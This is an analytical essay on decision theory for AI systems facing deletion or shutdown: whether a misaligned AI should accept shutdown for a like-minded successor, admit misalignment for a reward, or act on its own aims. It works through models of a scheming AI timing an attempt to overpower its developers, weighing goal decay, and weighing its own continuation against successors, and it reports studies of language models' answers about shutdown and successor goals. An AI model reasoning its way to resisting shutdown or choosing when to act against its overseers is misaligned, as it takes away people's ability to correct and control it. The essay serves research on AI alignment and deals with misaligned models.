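### Promises made by AI systems

The AI may not keep its side of the bargain either. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that promises to share the universe with humans if they let it become superintelligent. It argues that the AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake, and that once it is too powerful for humans to punish, it will have no practical reason to keep this one. Humans would have no way to tell an AI that meant to keep its word from one that didn't.

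The article compares the humans to someone considering a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is above 80 per cent, and further promises from the seller don't help the buyer judge that chance.

Agents that could understand each other's reasoning might solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, MIRI, designed a simple program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate even if their code is different. Humans can't yet examine an AI's reasoning well enough to make this kind of deal with it.

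If Anyone Builds It accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, but doubts that their promises would bind the more capable systems they become, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. This is a serious objection to letting an AI gain great power in return for a promise to use it well. It is a much weaker objection to Barnett's deal, in which the AI only has to make an admission now and doesn't have to promise anything about its later conduct. Developers can check any evidence that comes with the admission before they fulfil their side of the deal.

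Pan is most optimistic about buying evidence of misalignment for this reason. Research that nobody can evaluate for years and a promise not to seize power are both harder to buy. Redwood Research suggests delaying payment until people can check what the AI did. The delay would also give the AI a stake in a future where humans remain in control, but the AI would have to trust the humans for longer. If that lowered q from 80 to 40 per cent, the reward needed to match silence in the running example would double from 5 units to 10.

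## Leaving the aim to later agents

An agent that accepts death or shutdown for the sake of a like-minded successor expects the successor to act on their shared aim. But a successor that reasons the same way will face the same choice and may also leave the aim to a later agent. If every generation does this, no agent ever acts on the aim, and the first agent gained nothing by giving up its own chance to act.

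### Putting it off for ever

Suppose the owner of a badly damaged painting wants it restored. A restorer can make only one attempt, because a failure would ruin the canvas. The owner can order the attempt now or leave the painting to an heir, who may not care about it. If restorers never improve, the heir will have the same chance of success, so the owner gains nothing by waiting and risks an indifferent heir. If every owner waits anyway, the painting stays damaged, even if they all want it restored.

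Logicians know an extreme version of this problem as the procrastination paradox. An endless line of agents take turns at a button, and each is satisfied if either it or a later agent presses the button. An agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later one will press it. If each agent trusts the next one's reasoning, each can conclude that a later agent will press the button, so none of them does. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) connects this with a theorem that if each mathematical theory in an endless series proves the next one sound, then every theory in the series contains a falsehood about the ordinary whole numbers.

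According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves without a reason will put tasks off forever, because they can always do them later. An agent that hands a task to another agent also has the problem of giving that agent the right values.

Delay can be more tempting when prospects are improving. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, but the agent must give up a fixed amount of utility to maintain it. The agent can use up the whole reservoir at any time. If it believes it has unlimited time, it never does, because waiting one more step always looks better, and it keeps losing utility to maintenance.

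A deadline solves both problems. An agent that knows it is the last in line will press the button, so earlier agents have good reason to rely on it.

### How much better placed a later generation has to be

The risk of losing the values at each step also makes waiting costly. Let q_n be the chance that generation n achieves the aim if it tries, and let success be worth 1. Let s be the chance that the next generation shares the values if the present one defers. Suppose that any attempt, successful or not, uses up the only opportunity. The best that generation n can expect is then

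W_n = the larger of q_n and s × W_(n+1)

Generation n gets q_n by acting and s × W_(n+1) by deferring. The last generation has nobody to defer to, so it acts, and earlier generations can work backwards from its chance of success.

Suppose restorers are improving, so that four successive owners of the painting would have chances of success of 1, 5, 30 and 60 per cent. The table compares what each owner would get by acting with what they would get by deferring.

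| Generation | If s = 0.05 | If s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acts (0.01 against 0.0025) | Defers (0.01 against 0.048) |
| 2 | Acts (0.05 against 0.015) | Defers (0.05 against 0.12) |
| 3 | Acts (0.30 against 0.03) | Acts (0.30 against 0.24) |
| 4 | Acts (0.60) | Acts (0.60) |

With s at 0.05, the first owner should order the attempt at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. With s at 0.4, the first two owners should leave the attempt to the third. The chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.30, or 4.8 per cent, nearly five times the chance if the first owner acts immediately. There is still an 84 per cent chance that an indifferent heir will abandon the aim before anybody tries.

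The first owner's choice changes when s is about 0.18, because the third owner's 30 per cent chance is then worth 0.30 × s² = 0.01 to the first, the same as acting now.

If s is 0.05, the LessWrong commenter's figure for the chance of a like-minded successor, waiting for the next generation makes sense only if that generation is more than 20 times as likely to succeed as the agent is. Waiting for the one after that requires a chance more than 400 times as high. Because no chance can exceed 100 per cent, an agent whose own chance of success is above s should never defer in this model, however good its successors' prospects are. With s at 0.05, an agent with a 6 per cent chance of success should therefore act for itself.

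When s is below 1, some generation eventually acts. Suppose successive generations have chances of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on indefinitely of achieving the aim. If the values always survived (s = 1), each generation would do better by leaving the aim to the next, and none would ever act. With s at 0.9, the third generation acts, because a rise from 75 to 80 per cent does not make up for a one in ten risk of losing the values.

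In the model, each step carries a new and independent risk that the values will be lost. The commenter's 5 per cent was closer to a single uncertainty about whether training reproduces an AI's values. If it does, it may go on doing so, and the first generation can leave the aim to the fourth while multiplying by 0.05 only once instead of three times. The chance of success would then be 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the first generation acts. But this works only if the second generation knows that its values match the first's. If it doesn't know, it will also put the chance of a like-minded successor at 5 per cent, and will act on its own 5 per cent chance of success. Deferring would then give the first generation only a 0.25 per cent chance.

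Waiting also loses its appeal if a failed attempt doesn't harm later ones, as when one chemist's failure to find a cure doesn't stop the next from looking. Every generation should then try. With s at 0.4 and the same four chances of success, the first generation could expect about 10 per cent instead of 4.8 per cent.

### Goal decay

A single AI faces a similar choice if its own goal may change while it waits. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a schemer in training whose goal means nothing to humans, and describes the risks it takes by waiting. Before it is strong enough to succeed, further training may change its goal, its developers may correct it, or they may drop it because a rival's model is better or the board has fired the chief executive.

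If an AI performs well only to get through training, its performance no longer depends on which goal it has. Some people conclude that training would leave the goal alone, because nothing in training would push the goal to change. The essay argues that nothing in training would preserve the goal either.

According to the essay, the AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chance of success improves, which implies a best time to act. Suppose its chance of success is 10 per cent now and would be 20, 28 and 34 per cent after one, two and three months, and that each month of training reduces the value it would place on its later self's success by a fifth. Acting now is then worth 10 per cent of complete success, and acting after one, two or three months is worth 16, 17.9 or 17.4 per cent, so the AI should plan to act after two months.

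Such a plan can fail because a later version of the AI will decide by its own values. Suppose the change in the AI's goal reduces the value of success to the original version by 5 per cent after one month, 20 per cent after two, 45 per cent after three, 80 per cent after four and 100 per cent from the fifth month on. The chance of success starts at 10 per cent and rises by 2 percentage points a month. The original would like to act after one month. But the version that exists then measures change from its own goal, so it expects another month's wait to reduce the value of success by only 5 per cent while raising the chance of success from 12 to 14 per cent, and it waits. If each version expects the next one to act, they keep waiting for more than a year, and the eventual attempt is worth nothing to the original. The essay compares this to a thought experiment in which Gandhi accepts money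 for a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill, and then has less objection to taking the next one.

The essay also considers an AI that can neither succeed now nor wait until later. It might negotiate, or it might keep quiet because it saw nothing to gain by speaking. Developers running Barnett's deletion test couldn't tell an AI that kept quiet for this reason from one that accepted deletion for the sake of a successor.

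One reader of the essay objected that an AI could trade, seek legal rights or publish arguments for its values, and that its writings might still influence people after it was deleted. In the recursion, successful advocacy raises s, and an agent may be able to do it before it acts or defers. Another reader thought it extremely unlikely that AIs would have fixed goals, and so did not expect them to worry much about changes in training.

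Another doubted that early systems would follow the calculation, and expected some to act too soon and others to wait too long. Someone replied that an AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of success would probably be quite rational. The doubter agreed that it would understand the world rationally, but not that it would be rational about its own values and future selves, because training might never have selected for that. This doubt applies strongly to the recursion, in which an agent must predict the values and decisions of several generations.

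### Building a successor of one's own

An agent that builds its own successor might seem much more likely to pass on its values than one that leaves the work to developers. Many writers expect AIs to build successors if they can, because greater ability helps with almost any aim. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But a rational agent also has a reason to keep its goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) summarises Omohundro's argument that such an agent should never give itself different goals, because it is more likely to achieve its current ones if its future self still wants them.

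These two reasons conflict if improving an AI tends to change its goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks it does. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens humans.

He imagines a paperclip-making AI that tries several ways of passing on its goal. It could give a successor a copy of the objective its developers used in training. But if that objective gives each system credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor will be a rival. The two could instead share an objective that credits both for every paperclip either one makes. The successor still might not learn to want what the first AI wants, because training can instil the wrong goal, as it did in the video-game agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. The first AI might similarly have learned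 to care about bending metal into paperclips, while a more efficient successor learned to care about casting them. The successor would then be a disaster by the first AI's standards, even though it made more paperclips.

The AI could also make exact copies of itself. Salib replies that training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so the AI's goal will probably concern its own actions, and the copies would compete with it for metal.

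Whether an AI improves itself therefore depends, in his view, on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this danger, build a better AI, and make a better AI share its goals. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, because most people can understand it, while few can improve on the best AI systems and nobody knows how to align a much more capable one. He predicts that AIs of roughly human ability will stop at that level until they can solve alignment, at least if the decision is theirs. He adds in a footnote that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that perfectly shared its highest priorities.

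His argument exposes a weakness in the recursion, which treats s and q as separate. The later generations most likely to succeed may be the least likely to share the present one's values, because they differ most from it. Suppose that an AI with a 1 per cent chance of success could build a slightly better successor with a 3 per cent chance, or a far better one with a 30 per cent chance. If s is 0.5 for the slightly better successor and 0.03 for the far better one, the chance that the successor both shares the AI's values and succeeds is 1.5 per cent for the first and 0.9 per cent for the second. The AI should build the slightly better successor, but acting itself, with a 1 per cent chance, would be better than building the far better one.

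Salib's argument is weaker for improvements that don't change how an AI reasons, such as faster processors. He replies that building them would take time and risk exposing the AI, and that a very large increase in speed might change its priorities. An AI's copies also would not compete with it if its goal were impersonal. An AI that expects to be deleted may have no better option than a successor that only partly shares its goal.

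AIs may also find the alignment problem easier than humans do. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* considers whether an AI might trade with humans for help with it, and mostly concludes that it would not. One reader replied that two AI training processes probably produce minds much more like each other than like a human mind, so an AI would have a smaller difference to overcome. The author granted that some AIs might not care whether their goals changed, just as some people are happy at the thought of having their desires rewritten.

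Companies are now pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. The system did so without further guidance, and tried many changes when he asked it to improve the result. It showed none of the reluctance that Salib predicts. However, the new model was far too weak to threaten it, and the system may have had no lasting aims to protect.

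Hao and Ho (2026) studied the choice of a successor more directly in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, without giving them any new preferences. One set of statements identified the model with its goal, so that any system pursuing the same goal would also be the model. They then described a more capable successor and asked each model how to configure it. The original models chose to make it follow the human operator in 96 per cent of answers and made it their own continuation in 4 per cent. The models that identified with their goal made it their continuation in 44 per cent. When a scenario made one of these models the last holder of its goal, the model gave the successor the same goal in 98 per cent of answers.

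These models also approved their own shutdown in 95 per cent of answers when an identical system would replace them, compared with 52 per cent when the replacement was unrelated. The original models approved in 47 and 58 per cent respectively. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. The scenarios also let the models install a goal in the successor directly, so the results can't show whether an AI would be reluctant to accept shutdown if it doubted that the goal would last.

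### When similar agents choose alike

Salib expects that AIs that fear self-improvement could coordinate to refrain from it, even if each would gain by going ahead alone. One reason is that an AI may be able to predict what an exact copy of itself will do. Under evidential and functional decision theory, this kind of similarity bears directly on what the AI should choose.

Conitzer describes a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gains a party 1 unit, but each start also does 0.75 units of expected damage to both parties. If both start, each ends up with −0.5. If only one does, it gets 0.25 and the other gets −0.75. If neither does, both get zero. A party that follows causal decision theory will start, because starting gains it 0.25 units whatever the other does. But if the two are certain to choose alike, the only possible results for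 each are −0.5 and zero, so a party that follows evidential or functional decision theory will not start. If they are only likely to choose alike, a party that follows evidential decision theory should not start when the probability of their choosing alike is above two-thirds.

The same reasoning can favour accepting shutdown when many copies face the decision at once and developers will reuse a design only if nearly all of them accept. Between generations, it often has the opposite effect. Suppose that each generation has a 30 per cent chance of success, that s is 0.9, and that trying loses a generation 0.05 in other ways. Acting is worth 0.25. Deferring is worth 0.27 if the next generation acts, so deferring seems better. But the next generation is in the same position and will also defer if it reasons the same way. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its successors' choices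 should therefore expect nothing from deferring, and should act.

This reasoning still allows some deferrals, because similar agents choose alike only when they are in similar positions. In the example of the painting, all four owners can follow the same rule and still choose differently, because the third has a much better chance than the first.

A successor can be worth less to an AI facing deletion if it reasons the same way, because it would accept deletion too. Suppose that a company threatens to delete each new model. If the hope of a successor leads the first model to accept, it will also lead each later model with the same values and reasoning to accept. The first model gains only if some later one is better placed, perhaps because developers have come to trust the design and given it more freedom. If there is a one in four chance that the line of successors ever reaches that point,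 a successor that the first model valued at 100 units is worth only 25. In the running example, the expected gain from accepting shutdown then falls from 4 units to 1, which is less than the 2.5 units expected from the present option.

### Repayment by agents with other aims

An agent might also hope that a later one with different aims will reward it for accepting death or shutdown. They can't negotiate, but the first might accept because it predicts a reward, and the later one might give the reward because the first would not otherwise have accepted. Philosophers call this acausal trade. *Can the AI afford to wait?* mentions it as a way for an AI to secure part of its goal even if its successor wants something else, but doubts that such trade is practical for the confused early systems it discusses.

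Functional decision theory gives agents no motive to be generous to one another, though some people expect it to. An agent that wants paperclips will cooperate if doing so leads to more paperclips, which requires the other agent's behaviour to depend on its own. For example, it would not pay a machine that hands out its goods whether or not anyone pays.

Suppose a later AI would control 100 units of resources and is deciding whether to be the kind of agent that spends 10 of them on its predecessor's aims. It has a 5 per cent chance of existing if the predecessor accepts shutdown and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. If the predecessor accepts nine times out of ten whatever the later AI would do, the later AI can expect 4.6 units for itself if it would keep everything and 4.14 if it would share, so it should keep everything. If the predecessor could recognise an AI that would not share, and accepted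 only half the time in that case, the later AI could expect only 3 units by keeping everything and would do better to share.

Even then, only functional decision theory recommends paying. The later AI already exists when it decides whether to pay. Causal decision theory gives it no reason to pay because paying can't change the past, and evidential decision theory gives it none because paying is no longer evidence about whether it will exist. An AI that follows functional decision theory can still pay, because it treats its decision as the output of a procedure that its predecessor predicted.

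The predecessor would therefore have to predict the decision of a more capable mind that nobody has built yet, and accept shutdown only if it predicted a favourable one. An agent that accepts because the later AI seems fairly likely to be grateful does not meet this condition, because it would have accepted on the same evidence even if the later AI were going to be ungrateful. The later AI could probably work this out from records of what its predecessor knew. An agent that understood future minds well enough to make the trade might also understand them well enough to help create one that shared its values, and would then have much less need to trade.

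A later AI might have so much that spending 10 units would hardly matter to it. It would still need a reason to spend them on its predecessor's aims instead of its own. Without one, the predecessor should value the later AI only for whatever part of the predecessor's aims it would achieve while pursuing its own.

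## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

The LessWrong commenter thought an AI with strong long-term goals would let itself be shut down for even a small chance of a similar successor. In the condition for acceptance, (p_a − p_b) × U > q × V, a large enough U can make up for a very small difference between p_a and p_b. But an agent that puts an enormous value on a successor's achievements (U) may value its own (V) just as much.

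### When the stakes cancel

Suppose the present option would let the agent achieve its aim itself, and the agent would value its own success exactly as much as a successor's. V then equals U, and dividing both sides by U leaves

p_a − p_b > q

The agent should accept only if doing so raises the chance of a successor by more than the agent's own chance of success. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success should not accept if doing so raises the chance of a successor by only 4 percentage points. The size of the agent's goal, whether repairing a village well or filling a galaxy with paperclips, does not change this.

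The size of the stakes matters when one side is much larger than the other, as in Barnett's deal, where the AI weighs a modest reward against everything a successor might do. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and values every tonne equally. Its developers offer it 1,000 tonnes of steel for admitting that it is misaligned, and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will deliver. A successor might turn a planet with the Earth's mass, about 6 billion trillion tonnes, into paperclips. The AI should refuse the offer if staying silent raises the chance of such a successor by more than one in 12 billion billion.

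At these stakes, though, the steel itself hardly matters. If the deal also keeps the AI running, the AI may itself have some chance g of converting the planet. The deal is then worth about q × g planets, and the AI should accept shutdown only if p_a − p_b exceeds q × g. If silence raises the chance of a successor by one in a million, the AI should take the deal as long as g is above two in a million. The size of the stakes again cancels out, so very large stakes favour accepting shutdown only when the present option gives the agent almost no chance of the same large outcome.

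The commenter's own figures, a 5 per cent chance and a successor worth twenty times the reward, are not extreme. The dispute about tiny probabilities mainly concerns the hope, which Barnett attacked, that an agent drawn at random will share one's values.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun has to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal maximises expected utility and values every extra happy day as much as the last, without limit. When the mugger offers to bring back ten times the money tomorrow, Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep a promise of 2,000 times the money, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much.

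The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and would use them to keep any promise he made. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

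Baumann (2009) replies in *Counting on numbers* that a promise becomes less credible as the promised return grows. Pascal applies this reasoning to the mugger's promises of money but not to his promises of extra days of life by magic, which Pascal considers equally probable whatever their size. If he thought that doubling the number of days at least halved the chance of the promise being kept, the mugger could not improve the offer by promising more days.

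An agent facing shutdown can make the same mistake as the victim in Pascal's mugging, even if no one is trying to manipulate it. It might estimate a 5 per cent chance of a successor that shares its aims, then set U by imagining that the successor controls a galaxy. This ignores the probability, which may be tiny, that a successor with those aims would ever gain so much power.

The problem also remains if the agent refuses to believe in magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a present-day pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint. The stranger's argument relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it. An AI's hopes for a successor are closer to this case than to one involving magic, since later systems might really control vast resources.

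### Fifty thousand good trades

Another story makes it harder to say where such reasoning goes wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine somebody on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and cut its probability by a thousandth.

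| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | About 50% |
| 2,994 | 10^2,994 | About 5% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like a good one, yet somebody who makes all of them will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, so that for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure good. It may be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may be non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two. It would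 be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a violent loan shark for a party because a lottery ticket might win tomorrow, and timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops.

An agent facing shutdown could compare a guaranteed reward with a 99.9 per cent chance of a successor worth ten times as much, then compare that chance with a slightly smaller chance of a successor worth a hundred times the reward, and so on. These options can be hypothetical. If the agent prefers each option to the one before it and its preferences are transitive, it must prefer a negligible chance of a sufficiently valuable successor to the guaranteed reward.

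### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts this conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

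Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, for example, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. His arguments for the view do not assume that agents should maximise expected value.

One argument against ignoring very small probabilities assumes that multiplying every value in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Suppose an agent prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, however large. If it does not also prefer a guaranteed 0.001, then it would give up the 0.001 for a one-in-a-billion chance of some prize. Multiplying both rewards by 5,000 gives a guaranteed 5 against a larger prize at the same odds, and the agent now prefers the guaranteed reward, so its preference depends on the scale. If it instead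 prefers any guaranteed reward, however small, then its preferences must jump at some probability between one in a billion and certainty. At that point, it would refuse to exchange a tiny reward for an astronomical one that was very slightly less probable.

In another argument, Wilkinson shows that if an agent rejects fanaticism, its choice can depend on how uncertain it is about things it can't affect, such as the value of events in ancient Egypt. A guaranteed 5 units raises the total value of the world a little whatever happened in Egypt. If the agent is unsure enough about that total, the 5 units will hardly change the chance that the total reaches any given level. A small chance of an enormous prize can have a larger effect, so the total is at least as likely to reach any given level with the gamble as with the 5 units, and more likely to reach some levels. The gamble is then better on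 almost any theory. Yet an agent that rejects fanaticism may know that it would stop preferring the gamble once it learned what happened in Egypt, whatever that was.

Wilkinson reports an argument by Christian Tarsney that people are in fact this uncertain about how much value the universe contains, because they don't know how many planets are inhabited. If Tarsney is right, rejecting fanaticism would often make no practical difference for probabilities of one in a billion or more. But the argument applies only to agents that care about the total amount of something in the universe. No prize, however large, can make a fanatic of an agent that needs only one success, such as the chemist looking for a cure.

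Fanaticism has its own problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore give up any prize they had just won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either implies that some similar gamble is better than each of the gamble's possible results, or violates the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

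Under weak further assumptions, reckless agents also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could have built a utopia but spends nearly everything on looking for infinite value, which it is almost sure is impossible. A reckless AI would likewise ignore both its reward and any finite achievement of its successor. It would consider only whether acceptance or a deal gave it the better chance of an infinite outcome, and it might not know which did.

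### A ceiling on value

An agent that maximizes expected utility can avoid fanaticism if there is a ceiling on how much it values anything. If U can never exceed B, the smallest increase in the chance of a successor that can justify acceptance is q × V / B. With an even chance (q = 0.5) of a reward worth 5 (V = 5) and a ceiling of 100, this is 2.5 percentage points, however much the successor achieves. With a ceiling of a million, it is 2.5 in a million, so an agent with a high ceiling may still accept death or shutdown for a very small increase in the chance of a successor.

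Diminishing returns, which make some AIs cheap to bargain with, produce such a ceiling if they are steep enough. They can also make the choice depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose an AI's utility from x tonnes of paperclips is

u(x) = x / (x + 100)

which rises toward 1 but never reaches it. It can take an even chance of 5 tonnes, or accept shutdown for a 1 per cent chance that a successor will make 10,000. If there are no other paperclips, the deal is worth 0.024 and acceptance is worth 0.0099, so it should take the deal. If 1,000 tonnes already exist in a distant galaxy, the deal adds only about 0.0002 and acceptance adds 0.0008, so it should accept shutdown. The AI can't affect or use the paperclips in that galaxy, yet they reverse its decision.

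A ceiling can also make an agent extremely cautious. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, the agent should choose the first gamble to avoid the extra second of misery.

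These are serious objections to a ceiling on how much happy life or how many good lives can matter, but they are less serious for an agent whose aims are already limited. The chemist's ceiling comes from what she wants, so she doesn't need to adopt one to avoid a paradox.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up poor and close to death. An agent that treats probabilities below 1 in 10,000 as zero would disregard a one-in-a-billion chance of a successor, whatever the successor might achieve, but would still consider the commenter's 5 per cent chance.

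Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), supports a similar rule on practical grounds. Nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets people ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must also let them ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new threshold would need a margin of error too, as would each one after it, until people could ignore everything. He adds that the version Smith seems to prefer is compatible with fanaticism, because it puts the threshold below the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. Under that version, an AI comparing a reward with a one-in-a-billion chance of a successor that shares its values would still have to count that chance.

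A threshold also makes the answer depend on how the agent groups the possibilities. Suppose 1,000 later generations will exist if an AI accepts shutdown, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing its values. Taking a deal would rule them all out. If the AI considers each generation separately, every chance is below the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so it should take any deal with a positive expected value. If it considers them together, the chance of at least one match is about 1 per cent, far above the threshold. With U at 1,000, accepting shutdown is then worth nearly 10 units, compared with 2.5 for the deal.

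An agent could dismiss even the commenter's 5 per cent chance in this way. If it divided that chance among 1,000 equally likely kinds of like-minded successor, each would have a chance of 1 in 20,000, and the agent would ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. The agent considers how likely it is to get an outcome at least as good as a given one, and gives almost no weight to the most extreme results at either end of the range. It would therefore count the 1,000 generations together. But the problem returns when there are many decisions. Suppose 1,000 AIs with the same aim each face shutdown. Each AI that accepts adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a successor worth a million units to that aim, while the deal it could take instead is worth 2.5 units. If each AI decides separately, it ignores the successor and takes its deal, for a total of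 2,500 units. If they chose one policy for all, accepting would give about a 1 per cent chance of a successor, worth nearly 10,000 units, so they should all accept. Wilkinson observes that it is unclear whether agents should judge such decisions together or separately.

Tail discounting also has an odd effect near the threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls a trillionth of a percentage point below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. An agent with a threshold of 0.00001 can still be led to give up any guaranteed good for a 0.000011 chance of something larger. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts as fanatical as these or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

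Monton also argues from the fact that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of similar gambles, because the wins eventually make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough for extreme long shots to average out. This seems especially relevant to an agent deciding whether to accept its own death. Wilkinson answers that in moral matters many people make such choices, so their gambles can average out even if one person's can't. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that if agents consider the long series of choices each decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse will prefer to maximise expected value throughout.

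Neither reply helps much when an AI is hoping for a successor that shares its values. The AI may be one of a long series that face the same choice, but their gambles are not independent. If the 5 per cent chance reflects uncertainty about whether training reproduces an AI's values, either nearly all of them will have such successors or almost none will, so repeating the gamble doesn't average out the risk.

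### Weighting by risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative in "Risk and Rationality" (2013), in which a cautious agent gives an option's better outcomes less weight than their probabilities. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The weight rises with p, from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one.

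Suppose r(p) = p². An agent that accepts has a 5 per cent chance of a successor worth 100, and an agent that bargains has a 50 per cent chance of a reward worth 5 and no chance of a successor.

| | Acceptance | Bargain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | Acceptance |
| Risk-weighted utility | 0.05² × 100 = 0.25 | 0.5² × 5 = 1.25 | Bargain |

This agent can value the successor as much as an expected-utility maximiser would, but it puts less weight on a 5 per cent chance. If the bargain left an independent 1 per cent chance of a successor, its risk-weighted utility would rise only slightly, to about 1.28.

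Barnett's warning that acceptance is "extremely risky" makes sense on this theory. But risk-weighting alone does not prevent fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. In the example, the agent will accept once the successor is worth more than 500 units, whereas an expected-utility maximiser needs only 50. If the chance of a successor is one in a million, these thresholds rise to 1.25 trillion and 2.5 million. Even so, a valuable enough successor will always persuade the agent unless its utility has an upper limit.

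If the agent's own success would be worth as much as a successor's, and bargaining leaves no chance of a successor, the agent's attitude to risk makes no difference. It compares r(p_a) with r(q), and should accept only if p_a is larger than q, as under expected utility.

An agent may be unsure which of these theories is right. Some philosophers think it should then maximise expected utility across the theories, weighting each by how plausible it is. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that does so will be reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory, because a weighted sum has no upper limit if one of its parts has none. The agent could avoid this by acting on the theory it finds most plausible, but it would then ignore the others even if it found them almost as plausible.

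### How far a guess can carry the decision

All these theories start from a probability, and the commenter's 5 per cent was only illustrative. In the running example, the deal offers an even chance of 5 units but cuts the chance of a successor to a fifth of its original value. Accepting shutdown is better than taking the deal only if the original chance is above about 3.1 per cent. An agent that guessed 3 per cent would take the deal, and one that guessed 5 per cent would not. It's hard to see how anyone could tell which guess is more accurate without evidence about how training produces goals.

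A vague estimate can still be usable. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 9.5 per cent can use the average, 5 per cent. But an agent may have no basis for weighting the possibilities and be able to give only a range. If the range is 1 to 10 per cent, the expected gain from acceptance is between 0.8 and 8 units, compared with 2.5 from the deal. Wilkinson mentions proposals for choosing with imprecise probabilities. Some would make an agent indifferent in cases like this, and others would leave the ranking indeterminate.

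Larger stakes make precision unnecessary only if the agent can be confident about the bottom of its range. With U at 1,000, acceptance gains between 8 and 80 units, so the whole range favours it. But an agent that has invented its estimate may have no good reason to set the bottom at 1 per cent rather than one in a million.

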